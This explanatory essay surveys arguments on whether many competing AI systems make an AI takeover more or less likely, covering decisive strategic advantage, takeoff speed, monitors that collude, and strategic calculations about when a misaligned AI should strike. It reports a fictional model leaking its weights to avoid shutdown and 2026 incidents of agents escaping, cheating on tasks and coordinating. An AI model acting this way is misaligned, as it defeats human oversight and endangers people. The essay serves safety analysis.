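# Many competing AI systems and the odds of an AI takeover

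## What it means for one AI to dominate or for many to compete

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over the world and humans cannot take it back. Researchers who worry about takeover usually start from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. Such a system might defy people openly, or it might scheme, which means hiding its goals to gain or keep power later. Much AI safety research is meant to prevent misalignment or detect it in time. If that work failed and a misaligned AI tried to take power, companies, armies and governments would by then be running other AI systems, some perhaps nearly as capable. A separate question is how the number and variety of those other actors would change the attempt's chance of success.

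*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that an AI's success in taking power depends on both its absolute capability and the strength of the opposition it meets. An AI that hacks brilliantly by today's standards would still have to get past the cyber defenses of its own day, which other AIs may have built.

The overall risk is the probability that some AI attempts a takeover multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. The second probability is at issue here, and it is easy to misread because it affects the first. An AI that weighs its chances will tend to wait when they are poor, so strong rivals might prevent takeover mostly by deterring attempts. The few attempts that still occurred would be the promising ones, and their chance of success could be high even though the overall risk was low. The overall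 risk can also be high when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, if a great many AIs try.

### The vocabulary of dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made most of the terms in this debate standard. According to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom asked whether the first project to build very advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world, and whether it will use that lead to form a singleton.

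"Singleton" is the older word. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) traced it to informal remarks from 2002 and defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. A singleton can also contain a huge variety of independent agents with different aims, as a liberal state does.

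An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggested the United States in the first years of the atomic bomb as a possible example, since it might have been able to dominate the world but did not try. Another reader doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Nobody can settle that dispute now, and anyone trying to judge in advance whether an AI's lead was decisive would face the same difficulty.

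A world is unipolar if one AI, or one group acting as a unit, can override everyone else. It is multipolar if several AIs or AI-equipped actors hold comparable power and none can override the rest. A world with a strong leader is still multipolar if that leader could beat any single rival but would lose to a coalition of them.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People now usually call it fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years. Bostrom used a different scale, which can confuse readers of the older literature. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of an earlier chapter, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow only if it took decades or centuries. A three-month takeoff, which people would now usually call fast, was therefore moderate on his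 scale.

### How to count AIs

Software is easy to copy, so a count of AIs could give almost any number. A company may run a million instances of one model at once, but if they all work toward the same end, they are one party in a contest for power, just as an army is. Two models from a single company may be two parties if each has its own goals and would gain at the other's expense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar definition in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They treat a body of AI machinery of any size as a single AI as long as it "does not seriously compete with itself" while it grows. Instances that pursue the same end are therefore parts of one AI. They suspect that whether to call them one AI or many is more a question of words than of substance, because AIs did not evolve as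 organisms with clear boundaries between individuals.

Carlsmith used to treat a set of instances as one agent if they worked toward the same consequences in the world and shared a causal history, so an AI and the successors it trained to share its goals would count as one. In a 2025 essay, he leaned toward a simpler definition in which each copy of a given set of weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) is a separate AI. He concedes that this has odd results. A chat with one assistant may draw on several copies of the same weights, and it feels wrong to call that a conversation with several AIs.

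The simpler definition has the merit of not assuming cooperation. Copies of one model probably share long-term goals, but each could want power for itself in particular, a case Carlsmith compares to cloning a psychopathic egoist. Developers might also monitor or block communication between copies. The supplement's definition is more useful for judging a struggle over power, because it counts the sides. But as Carlsmith cautions, identical weights suggest but don't prove that two instances are on the same side.

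The number of competing sides also depends on who controls the AIs. Grace pointed out that the instances of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because different people would be directing them to different ends. She called this the usual outcome for new technologies. Suppose ten governments license the same model. There are ten parties if the model serves each government faithfully, but if it is misaligned and all its copies share a goal of their own, there is one party with a foothold in ten governments. The number of sides can therefore depend on whether alignment worked, which the licenses alone don't show.

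The number of competing AIs can also change after they are first deployed. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an American model called Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned, decides to cooperate. The two avoid a fight and form something like a corporate merger, combining hundreds of thousands of instances of both into one entity so that neither can betray the other. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement raises a related possibility, in which several AIs build a single successor that represents a combination of their goals. Neither text shows that such mergers are likely.

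### Speed and number are separate questions

Carlsmith distinguished a fast takeoff from a concentrated one, which leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else, and noted that a takeoff can be fast without any actor getting far ahead of the others. Discussions of AI risk often associate a fast takeoff with a single winner and a slow takeoff with widely spread power, because if progress is very fast, a project a few months behind may be unable to catch up.

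The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reached a sharper version of this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is once power-seeking AI exists. In their simplest model there are two AIs. The first tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Let *T* be the time either AI needs for takeoff, *L* the lag between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second, *A* the time needed to prepare an attack and *D* the time needed to prepare a defense. The first AI can strike at time *T* + *A*. The second is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. The first therefore wins if

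*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*.

*T* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *A* < *L* + *D*. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 10, a second AI that lags by 15 days is ready five days before the attack and survives. If it lags by 25 days, the attack comes five days before it is ready. It makes no difference whether takeoff lasted a month or five years.

The cancellation assumes that both AIs take off in the same amount of time and that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the other three quantities. The second assumption is doubtful. According to Grace's summary, one of Bostrom's central points is that a faster takeoff widens the gap in capability between the leader and the rest. A wider gap could well shorten the attack or lengthen the defense. Speed and number are thus distinct but probably influence each other, and all four combinations remain possible.

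| | One party can override the rest | Several parties hold comparable power |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff (weeks or months)** | One company's AI takes over its own research and goes from human level to far beyond it in two months, while every other project is still short of human level. | Three American companies start the year about a month apart, and a Chinese rival catches up by stealing a model, as in the AI Futures Project scenario. |
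| **Slow takeoff (years)** | One AI earns a little more than its competitors each year and spends the money on computing hardware and research, until no coalition can stop it. | Many companies and states deploy AIs of similar strength, which gradually come to run factories, banks and ministries. |

People tend to overlook the possibility of a slow takeoff with one winner. A slow takeoff gives everyone more time to react, but power may still become concentrated because a small advantage can compound over years. A fast takeoff with several contenders is closer to the present state of the industry. The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario partly because a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its earlier and better-known scenario, *AI 2027*, one company dominated the American race.

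### Losing control to many AIs

Carlsmith argued that humans could lose power to AIs even in a multipolar world, where no single AI can take over. What matters for humanity is whether humans as a whole end up without power, and many AIs can bring that about as well as one. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to them even though humans compete with one another and no single person or institution rules the world. He thought the human position would be tenuous, whatever the speed of takeoff, if nearly all of the most capable AIs were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth.

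Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another page of their supplement, that it "doesn't really matter" whether one AI or a collection of AIs carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense. They are right about how bad the outcome would be, but the number of AIs could greatly affect how likely it is, because a plan that needs many participants can fail in ways that a plan with one cannot.

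Carlsmith's 2025 essay offers terms for those differences. It divides ways of keeping an AI safe into motivation control, which shapes what the AI wants, and option control, which shapes what it can do, for example through monitoring and computer security. A vulnerability condition exists when an AI, or a set of AIs, would have a real chance of succeeding at some kind of rogue behavior if nobody actively restricted its options. The condition is local if, for example, a model could tamper with its own training but had no prospect of escaping, let alone seizing power. It is global if a failure of control would create a non-trivial chance of humans losing control altogether.

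In the extreme case, a single AI has a decisive strategic advantage and can easily take over on its own. Carlsmith observes that the classic argument for AI risk is simplest in this case. The AI has little reason to fear failure, and it has so many routes to power that it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. Even a mild preference for having power may then be enough to motivate a takeover. Most global vulnerability conditions are less extreme. An AI with a modest chance of success is like a person who might get away with robbing the local drug store. Whether it tries depends on how much it wants what it would gain, how it feels about the steps involved, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with the alternative.

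Carlsmith distinguishes between coordinated and uncoordinated attempts at a takeover that needs several AIs. If an AI assigned to monitor another knowingly approves its dangerous behavior, the two are coordinating, even if they never exchange a message. An attempt is uncoordinated if, for example, the best model at one company goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that model then goes rogue for its own reasons.

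A takeover by many AIs, whether coordinated or not, requires more conditions than a takeover by one. Several systems have to be misaligned instead of just one. In a coordinated takeover, the AIs must also be able to cooperate, each must prefer a share of the winnings to its other options, and they must not strike a deal that leaves some humans with real power. In an uncoordinated takeover, the failures must come close enough together that people cannot correct the first before the second begins. These extra conditions are grounds for some optimism about a world of many AIs, but how much depends on how hard they are to meet. If the same training methods produce the same flaws everywhere, several of the conditions could be met at once.

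Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a single superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage, largely because other powerful AIs would help to secure computers, watch the strongest system and oppose it if necessary. But people who depend on those AIs are also vulnerable to them, because the AIs might team up or each might stop following instructions on its own. He therefore expects some kind of global vulnerability condition by default. He names several things that could weaken this conclusion: AI tools that do not pursue long-term goals, technology whose workings humans can verify, the resources that humans already hold, and areas where defense is easy enough for weaker systems to contain stronger ones. Even if humans are vulnerable, a takeover might not follow, because the AIs might never want to attempt one.

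There are four competing views of what would happen in a world with many powerful AIs. In the first, the leading AI gets far enough ahead to take over regardless of its rivals. In the second, competing AIs keep one another in check. In the third, rival AIs side with each other against humans. In the fourth, humans gradually lose power without any one AI taking over. Which view is closest to the truth depends on five disputed questions: how far ahead a leader can get, whether defenders who hold most of the resources can stop an attacker, whether AIs from different developers go wrong in the same way, whether AIs can make lasting agreements and would include humans in them, and how much governments, armies and companies contribute to the balance of power.

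## The view that the first leader wins

On the first view, a world of many powerful AIs is temporary. Several projects may reach human-level AI at about the same time, but one of them eventually gets so far ahead that the others can't stop it.

Part of the case rests on an asymmetry that a reader raised in the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter. An AI that fails to gain a decisive advantage during takeoff can still gain one later, while an AI that already has one can keep it by capping the power that anyone else acquires. If the chance that some party gains such an advantage were 10 percent in each decade, it would be about 65 percent over a century. The risk might not stay constant, since rivals could use the time to build better defenses or set up inspections. But anyone who expects a balance among AIs to last has to explain what would maintain it.

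### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

Bostrom expected a winner to emerge during takeoff. His argument has four premises: AI speeds up AI research, a lead in time then becomes a larger lead in capability, a leader far enough ahead can stop its rivals, and that leader has reason to stop them.

For the first premise he wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio,

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it, weighted by quality, and *R* is how strongly the system resists improvement. Human engineers supply most of *O* at first. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in *I* also raises *O*. If *O* equals *I* and *R* is constant, growth is exponential. If *R* falls as the system improves, growth is faster still. In one of his illustrations, a system that has been doubling in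 capability every 18 months reaches the crossover, doubles again in 7.5 months and is a thousand times more capable in just under 18.

The argument depends on how *R* changes as the system improves. If improvements get harder to find at the same rate as the system gets better at finding them, *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel, and the system improves at a steady pace instead of explosively. Bostrom admitted that nobody knew how *R* would change. He also noted that growth takes longer when it depends on building new computers and factories. We can safely assume that AI helps with AI research, but it is much less certain that this help compounds.

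The second premise does not require a fast takeoff by today's standards. Bostrom imagined a project that takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. The leader could dominate even though the two takeoffs overlap by half a year, because it reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Six months is an ordinary lag for a strategic technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the two countries put their first people in space about a month apart.

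Followers can narrow a lead by copying the leader, however. Bostrom replied that a project too far behind might be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it learned of them. He added that an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. But the company developing it does, and as long as people run the project, they can leak its secrets or let someone steal the model.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the third premise in a reply that Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the advantage outweighs its small size. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to be roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that a project could win by overpowering armies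 or stealing wealth, without outproducing the world economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments seemed more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

His figure depends on the budget. A project that spends 100 billion dollars, closer to the scale of today's largest AI efforts, would need a hundredfold gain by the same calculation. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised the world. They disagreed mostly about how likely such changes are. Bostrom expected governments to nationalize promising projects once they understood the stakes, and thought a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire. A leader could therefore lose its lead before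 it was strong enough to defend it.

The fourth premise concerns motive. Bostrom argued that an AI might lack several of the things that restrain human groups from seizing the world. Few states would risk all their territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI whose goals always benefit from more resources might take that bet. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later turn on the remaining 25. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem, though copies of one model might if each wanted power for itself.

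This shows that an AI could lack the usual restraints. Whether real systems would lack them depends on what their training produces, which Bostrom's argument cannot establish. However, competition may itself give an AI a reason to attempt a takeover. A misaligned AI with no rivals can wait until it is nearly certain to win, while one that expects a competitor to overtake it next year may have to act now or lose its chance. Rivals could therefore prompt a takeover attempt and be too weak to stop it.

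### Yudkowsky and the one project that outgrows the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the first two premises on a blog in late 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "local" that the increase would happen in one AI, which would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes his prediction in full.

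*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the exchange, opens with Hanson asking readers to imagine UberTool, a company that builds tools for improving its own tools. UberTool keeps the best ones to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to trying this. His team used its own tools to build better ones, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which one team cannot supply.

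Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart was the wrong precedent and that the human brain was a better one, since humans did come to dominate every other species. He attributed the difference mainly to cumulative advantage and what he called recursivity. Cumulative advantage is the degree to which past wins help a competitor win again. Recursivity is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for further work or changes the competitor's own design. Engelbart's software made his engineers somewhat more productive, but they still had to invent the next version with the same brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the intelligence doing the inventing.

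He also said that one AI might grow in a way no tool company can, by taking over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against other AIs. Many users can share a good design, but computing power is limited, so the first mover would have a resource that latecomers could not get by copying its ideas.

Neither precedent fits modern AI well. Brains evolved with no competitors copying the design, and Engelbart's tools could not do research by themselves. So far, AI has advanced through many improvements at several companies, using enormous amounts of hardware, which looks more like the process Hanson described. But Yudkowsky's prediction concerned what happens once an AI can do the research itself, so years of shared progress before that point do not refute it.

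### Can a slow takeoff also produce a winner?

Christiano expected AI to transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that picture for the sake of argument. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or a single AI would become able to take over.

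Kokotajlo began with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and later ships made those obsolete in turn. Fighter planes facing planes built 30 years earlier would have been limited only by their ammunition. He thought the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating everyone. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year lead becomes equivalent to a lead of between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

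The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because no great power ever had such a lead over the others. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy, noting that the Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. The German example is also weak because an army of 1939 would have found no suppliers in 1910 for much of what it used. Similarly, a company years ahead in AI would depend on a less advanced economy for chips, electricity and equipment.

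Christiano's reply centered on this dependence, and it is the main objection to the view. A leading project that sells its discoveries lets others learn from them. One that keeps them secret gives up revenue that would pay for computing power, and it may lose ground to companies that trade with one another and so benefit from each other's private advances. Kokotajlo had argued that investors will fund an unprofitable AI company for years, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind. But if AI is making the economy grow very fast, investors who stay out of the boom for three years might end up too poor to keep funding the project.

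A company can get around the dilemma by selling the use of a model without revealing how the model was made, and a government could do so by taxing the boom and spending the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo responded that small groups often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company, already controlled by its AIs, that takes over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

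In a note at the top of the 2019 post, Kokotajlo promised a much better version within two weeks. He never finished it, because he found a mistake that his critics had missed. In January 2021 he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that his "original argument was wrong."

He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If research then becomes ten times faster everywhere, the rival finds 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the leader less than four months' lead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

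Whether a leading project can gain a decisive advantage depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that rely entirely on their own ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps both projects, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. He concluded that a decisive advantage is hard to get in a widely distributed takeoff, though he thought a company could probably get one if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

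A reader asked whether a leader's power to dominate depends on its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, a leader could become more dangerous even as its lead in time shrinks.

### A few months between companies

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra applied the argument to the present industry. She observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. That closeness might not protect anyone once AI greatly accelerates AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference between their systems. If two companies were three months apart and research at both became ten times faster, the leader would be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

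Cotra thinks that if a company had such a lead around the time AIs match human researchers, there is a good chance it would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other AIs and ordinary institutions might then be unable to defend against it. If Anthropic had that lead, for example, people might have to rely on its model, Claude, to protect them from Claude. She stresses that this depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

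Cotra's argument also depends on whether a three-month lead stays three months long, which is where Kokotajlo went wrong in 2019. Her scenario holds up better against his correction than his own did, because the two companies would be nearly identical and most of the acceleration would come from each company's AIs working on its private research. If discoveries still leaked quickly, the follower would catch up faster than her argument allows.

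Cotra worries mainly that a company or its chief executive could gain this power, but a misaligned AI in the same position would have the same advantage. Keeping several companies evenly matched might prevent this, but a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders verifying both. The first rule would help competitors and governments keep up, but it would not help much if the model were misaligned, since every customer would then depend on copies of the same untrustworthy system.

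### What would count against the view

Close competition today is only weak evidence against a future winner, because Bostrom and Cotra both expect the gap to open after AIs take over much of the research. Better evidence will come as AIs take over that work. The second premise would be doubtful if followers caught up in less and less time as research accelerated, so that the leader's advantage in capability never grew. It would also count against the view if companies that kept their best models private fell behind companies that sold them, or if vastly more AI labor produced only modest gains because a shortage of chips still delayed experiments.

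Another test is to have older models defend computer systems against newer ones. If a model six months behind can reliably keep out the best attacker even while progress is very fast, a six-month lead is not decisive in that domain. These tests would have to include unreleased models. Cotra warns that a leader might keep its most advanced AI to itself, and public products could then look evenly matched while the real gap grew.

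## The view that competing AIs hold one another in check

On the second view, a misaligned AI that tried to take power would probably fail because other AIs would be strong enough to stop it. Several independent arguments support this view. Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler give reasons to doubt that a single AI will ever get far ahead of the others. The other arguments concern what happens once many powerful AIs exist, including many misaligned ones.

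### Many firms and many small improvements

Hanson's case against a lone winner rests on his view of intelligence. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that he thinks most innovation consists of "lots of little things", with a bigger one now and then. He notes that no academic field advances in big jumps, judging by how often researchers cite each paper. He sees intelligence the same way, as a large collection of tools that are each useful for some things and not others, and says most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones.

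If Hanson is right, a project that wants to outgrow the rest of the world has to improve thousands of tools faster than everyone else put together. AI that helps write better software would speed this up, but competitors would have similar AI and would speed up too. Hanson asks Bostrom and Yudkowsky why the feedback should be so much stronger inside one project than outside it. He compares the winning project they imagine to a medieval blacksmith who invents industry in his own forge and uses it to rule the city, whereas real industry needed thousands of inventions, made and used in thousands of places.

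In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson considered a scenario in which one AI rapidly outgrows the rest and its goals change radically as it does so. He put the probability at "much less than one percent". He argued that few technologies advance in big jumps, few improve many abilities at once, and few powerful ones stay secret within one project for long. If one technology in five had each property, and the three were unrelated, only one in 125 would have them all. He also thought that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would notice if its goals changed that much.

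This reasoning is less reassuring about AI than about technology in general. Leading models already improve in many abilities at once, so one of the three unlikely conditions holds. The other two, big jumps and lasting secrecy, have not been typical of the industry so far, but both could become more likely once AIs do most of the research inside a company.

Hanson's record as a forecaster is mixed. In the AI Impacts conversation he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which is very hard to believe now. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also says he was wrong about Cyc, a project to build an intelligent machine from a huge database of facts and the logical connections between them. Anyone who thinks intelligence is mostly accumulated detail would find Cyc promising, but general methods of learning from data worked far better. Both mistakes suggest that he underestimated what a few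 general methods could do. They count less against his claim that no project will get far ahead of the others, because several companies adopted those methods and stayed close together.

Hanson's argument also allows for rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a reader who sides with Yudkowsky, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every 15 years. Hanson expects many firms to share in that growth, so there would be no single winner.

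### Services instead of agents

Drexler questions whether very capable AI has to be an agent, a system that pursues goals of its own choosing across many situations. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI consists of many services. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about projects that the nonprofit Foresight Institute might fund, explains that each service delivers a specialized result using limited time and resources. Most of what people do can be described as tasks, and so can creating a new service. A large enough collection of services could therefore do everything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research.

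A company that wants a new drug could use one AI service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and a third to design the clinical trial. Each can be far better at its task than any human expert without having any goal concerning who holds power, and each stops when its task ends. If AI research works the same way, AI can speed it up without any single AI becoming more powerful as a result, so Bostrom's first premise can be true and his conclusion false.

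Computer security offers a way to keep the services apart. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, a small operating-system core that lets each component reach only the memory and other components it has explicit permission to use. Mathematical proofs show that this isolation holds, and systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Whatever its goals, an AI service that can read only toxicity data has few ways to help a conspiracy.

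Drexler's argument shows that AI need not form one agent, but customers may want agents anyway. Someone has to decide which services to call and what to do when the results conflict, and a system that makes these decisions itself is more useful than a set of separate services. Companies have moved toward such systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents were automating several-hour programming tasks by the end of 2025. And if the services run on copies of one misaligned model that share a goal, they are separate in name only unless something like seL4 enforces the separation.

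### One draw or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that powerful AIs will be agents that seek power, which Hanson and Drexler doubt, and ask whether people would be safer with one such AI or with many. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good result. If many AIs survive, about 10 percent of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people have a better chance with that minority of allies than with a single victorious AI.

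The thought experiment assumes that the draws are independent. With ten independent AIs, the chance of at least one ally is 65 percent, and with 50 it is over 99 percent. But if all the AIs share whatever flaws their common training methods produce, they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and adding more of them does not improve safety.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned, and the odds depend heavily on how large that critical mass must be. Suppose there are 100 independent AIs of equal strength, each with a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least five are aligned is about 98 percent, but the chance that at least 20 are aligned is about 0.2 percent. With so many AIs, the aligned share will probably be close to 10 percent, which helps only if that share is enough. If people need a fifth of the AIs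 on their side, failure is almost certain, and they would be better off with a single AI.

Counting AIs also leaves out how powerful each one is. Ten aligned AIs out of 100 might control half the world's computing power or almost none of it. And they might use their share less effectively than misaligned AIs, which can lie, steal and endanger bystanders more freely. Researchers use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the hope that aligned AIs can keep up.

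However, the 10 percent could rise over time. If the first powerful AI can take over, its developers have to get alignment right the first time. If it can't, they can study what went wrong and train the next one differently, as engineers do with most technologies. A world that began with one aligned AI in ten might later have five in ten. This advantage is separate from that of having many draws at once. It would remain even if all the AIs of one generation shared a flaw, as long as people noticed the flaw and could still correct it.

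### How misaligned rivals could protect people

People might be safe even with few aligned AIs, because misaligned AIs with different goals would get in each other's way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity's position to that of a small state, which can often exert influence as part of a coalition. If two hostile groups of AIs held 48 and 47 percent of the world's power, and people and their few allies held the other 5 percent, either group could gain a majority with human help. Each would then have a reason to offer people something. The human share would lose most of its value if the two groups made a deal with each other.

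The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) suggests that an AI might protect people purely out of rivalry. If killing everyone would benefit a competitor more than it would benefit the AI, the AI has reason to prevent it. Wu also argues that blocking a bid for power usually takes less time than completing one, since a second AI can stop the first without becoming capable of ruling the world itself, perhaps by developing a way to keep its own computers running under attack.

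That is the strongest reason to expect a balance, since it assumes very little about the AIs' motives. The followers can also join forces against the leader, but only if they notice the threat in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves argue provisionally that an attack takes less time to prepare than a defense, in which case the first AI in their model would win. They think a world of many AIs would be safer, but they don't assume we will get one.

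### Striking too early

An AI that expects rivals to overtake it may have to attempt a takeover before it is ready. If it is still too weak to win, rivalry might protect people by provoking an attempt that fails.

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 2 percent chance of overpowering humanity today, and this chance triples every year as the AI gathers money, hardware and knowledge. With no rivals it should wait about three and a half years, until it is nearly certain to win. With rivals, it must also win the contest that follows. Let *P* be its chance of overpowering humanity and *N* the number of AIs that will contend for power, including itself. If they are all equally likely to win, its overall chance is

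*P*/*N*.

If *N* starts at one and doubles every year, the AI has a 54 percent chance against humanity after three years and a one-in-eight chance against the other AIs. Its overall chance is then almost 7 percent, so it still does better by waiting. If instead *P* doubles every year while *N* triples, the AI's overall chance falls from 2 percent to 1.3 percent in the first year and keeps falling. Its best option is to strike at once, although it will almost certainly fail.

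An AI may also see its own successor from the same company as a competitor, because developers replace their models every few months and each round of training can change a model's goals. A weak AI that knows it is about to be retired has the least to lose by attempting a takeover.

Several things would make an AI wait. Its power might grow faster than its rivals', as in the first calculation. It might find a way to hold them back, for example by sabotaging their training or staging an incident that people blame on a competitor. It might expect its successors to share its goals, or it might bargain with its rivals to divide the winnings. It could also be content with much less than the whole world. The calculation assumes that it gets nothing unless it wins everything, but an AI doing well enough under human rule has little reason to gamble on a 2 percent chance.

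Even if AIs strike early, people are safer only if they learn from the failures. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if the first few failures lead people to shut down similar systems and improve their defenses, most of the hundred attempts never happen. A failed attempt could also do terrible damage before anyone stopped it.

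Incidents in 2026 show that a company may be slow to warn others when its AIs misbehave. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse than the company's first announcements implied. The agents had cheated on tasks, acquired resources and coordinated with one another in large groups. They could have done all this without fearing that rivals would overtake them, so the incidents are weak evidence that rivalry makes AIs act early. They are better evidence that capable AIs will misbehave before they are able to take over.

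### Naam's political case

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam prefers a world of many AIs mainly because he fears concentrated power. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, July 2026) contrasts two ideas of a safe future, which he calls Singleton and Plural. In Singleton, safety depends on a single extremely powerful AI being flawlessly designed and on the people who happened to build it first being trustworthy. In Plural, safety depends on billions of people having access to many AIs, on decentralized systems that can survive the loss of a part, and on checks and balances.

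Naam puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. He argues that plural societies have lasted and have done the most for the freedom and well-being of their people, while over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He considers runaway AI a largely hypothetical danger by comparison. He concedes that a plural world will have accidents, malicious uses and unintended side effects, and calls it "sometimes *dangerous*". Rod Deyo, a reader, replied under the essay that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

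In November, Naam made the case in more detail in an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026). He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up in the United States hearing his family's stories of a government that routinely lied. He argues that broad access to AI lets defenders secure their own systems, and he wants people to use AIs to check one another's AIs. He thinks several companies with closed models are much less risky than one, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further reduce the danger of monopoly.

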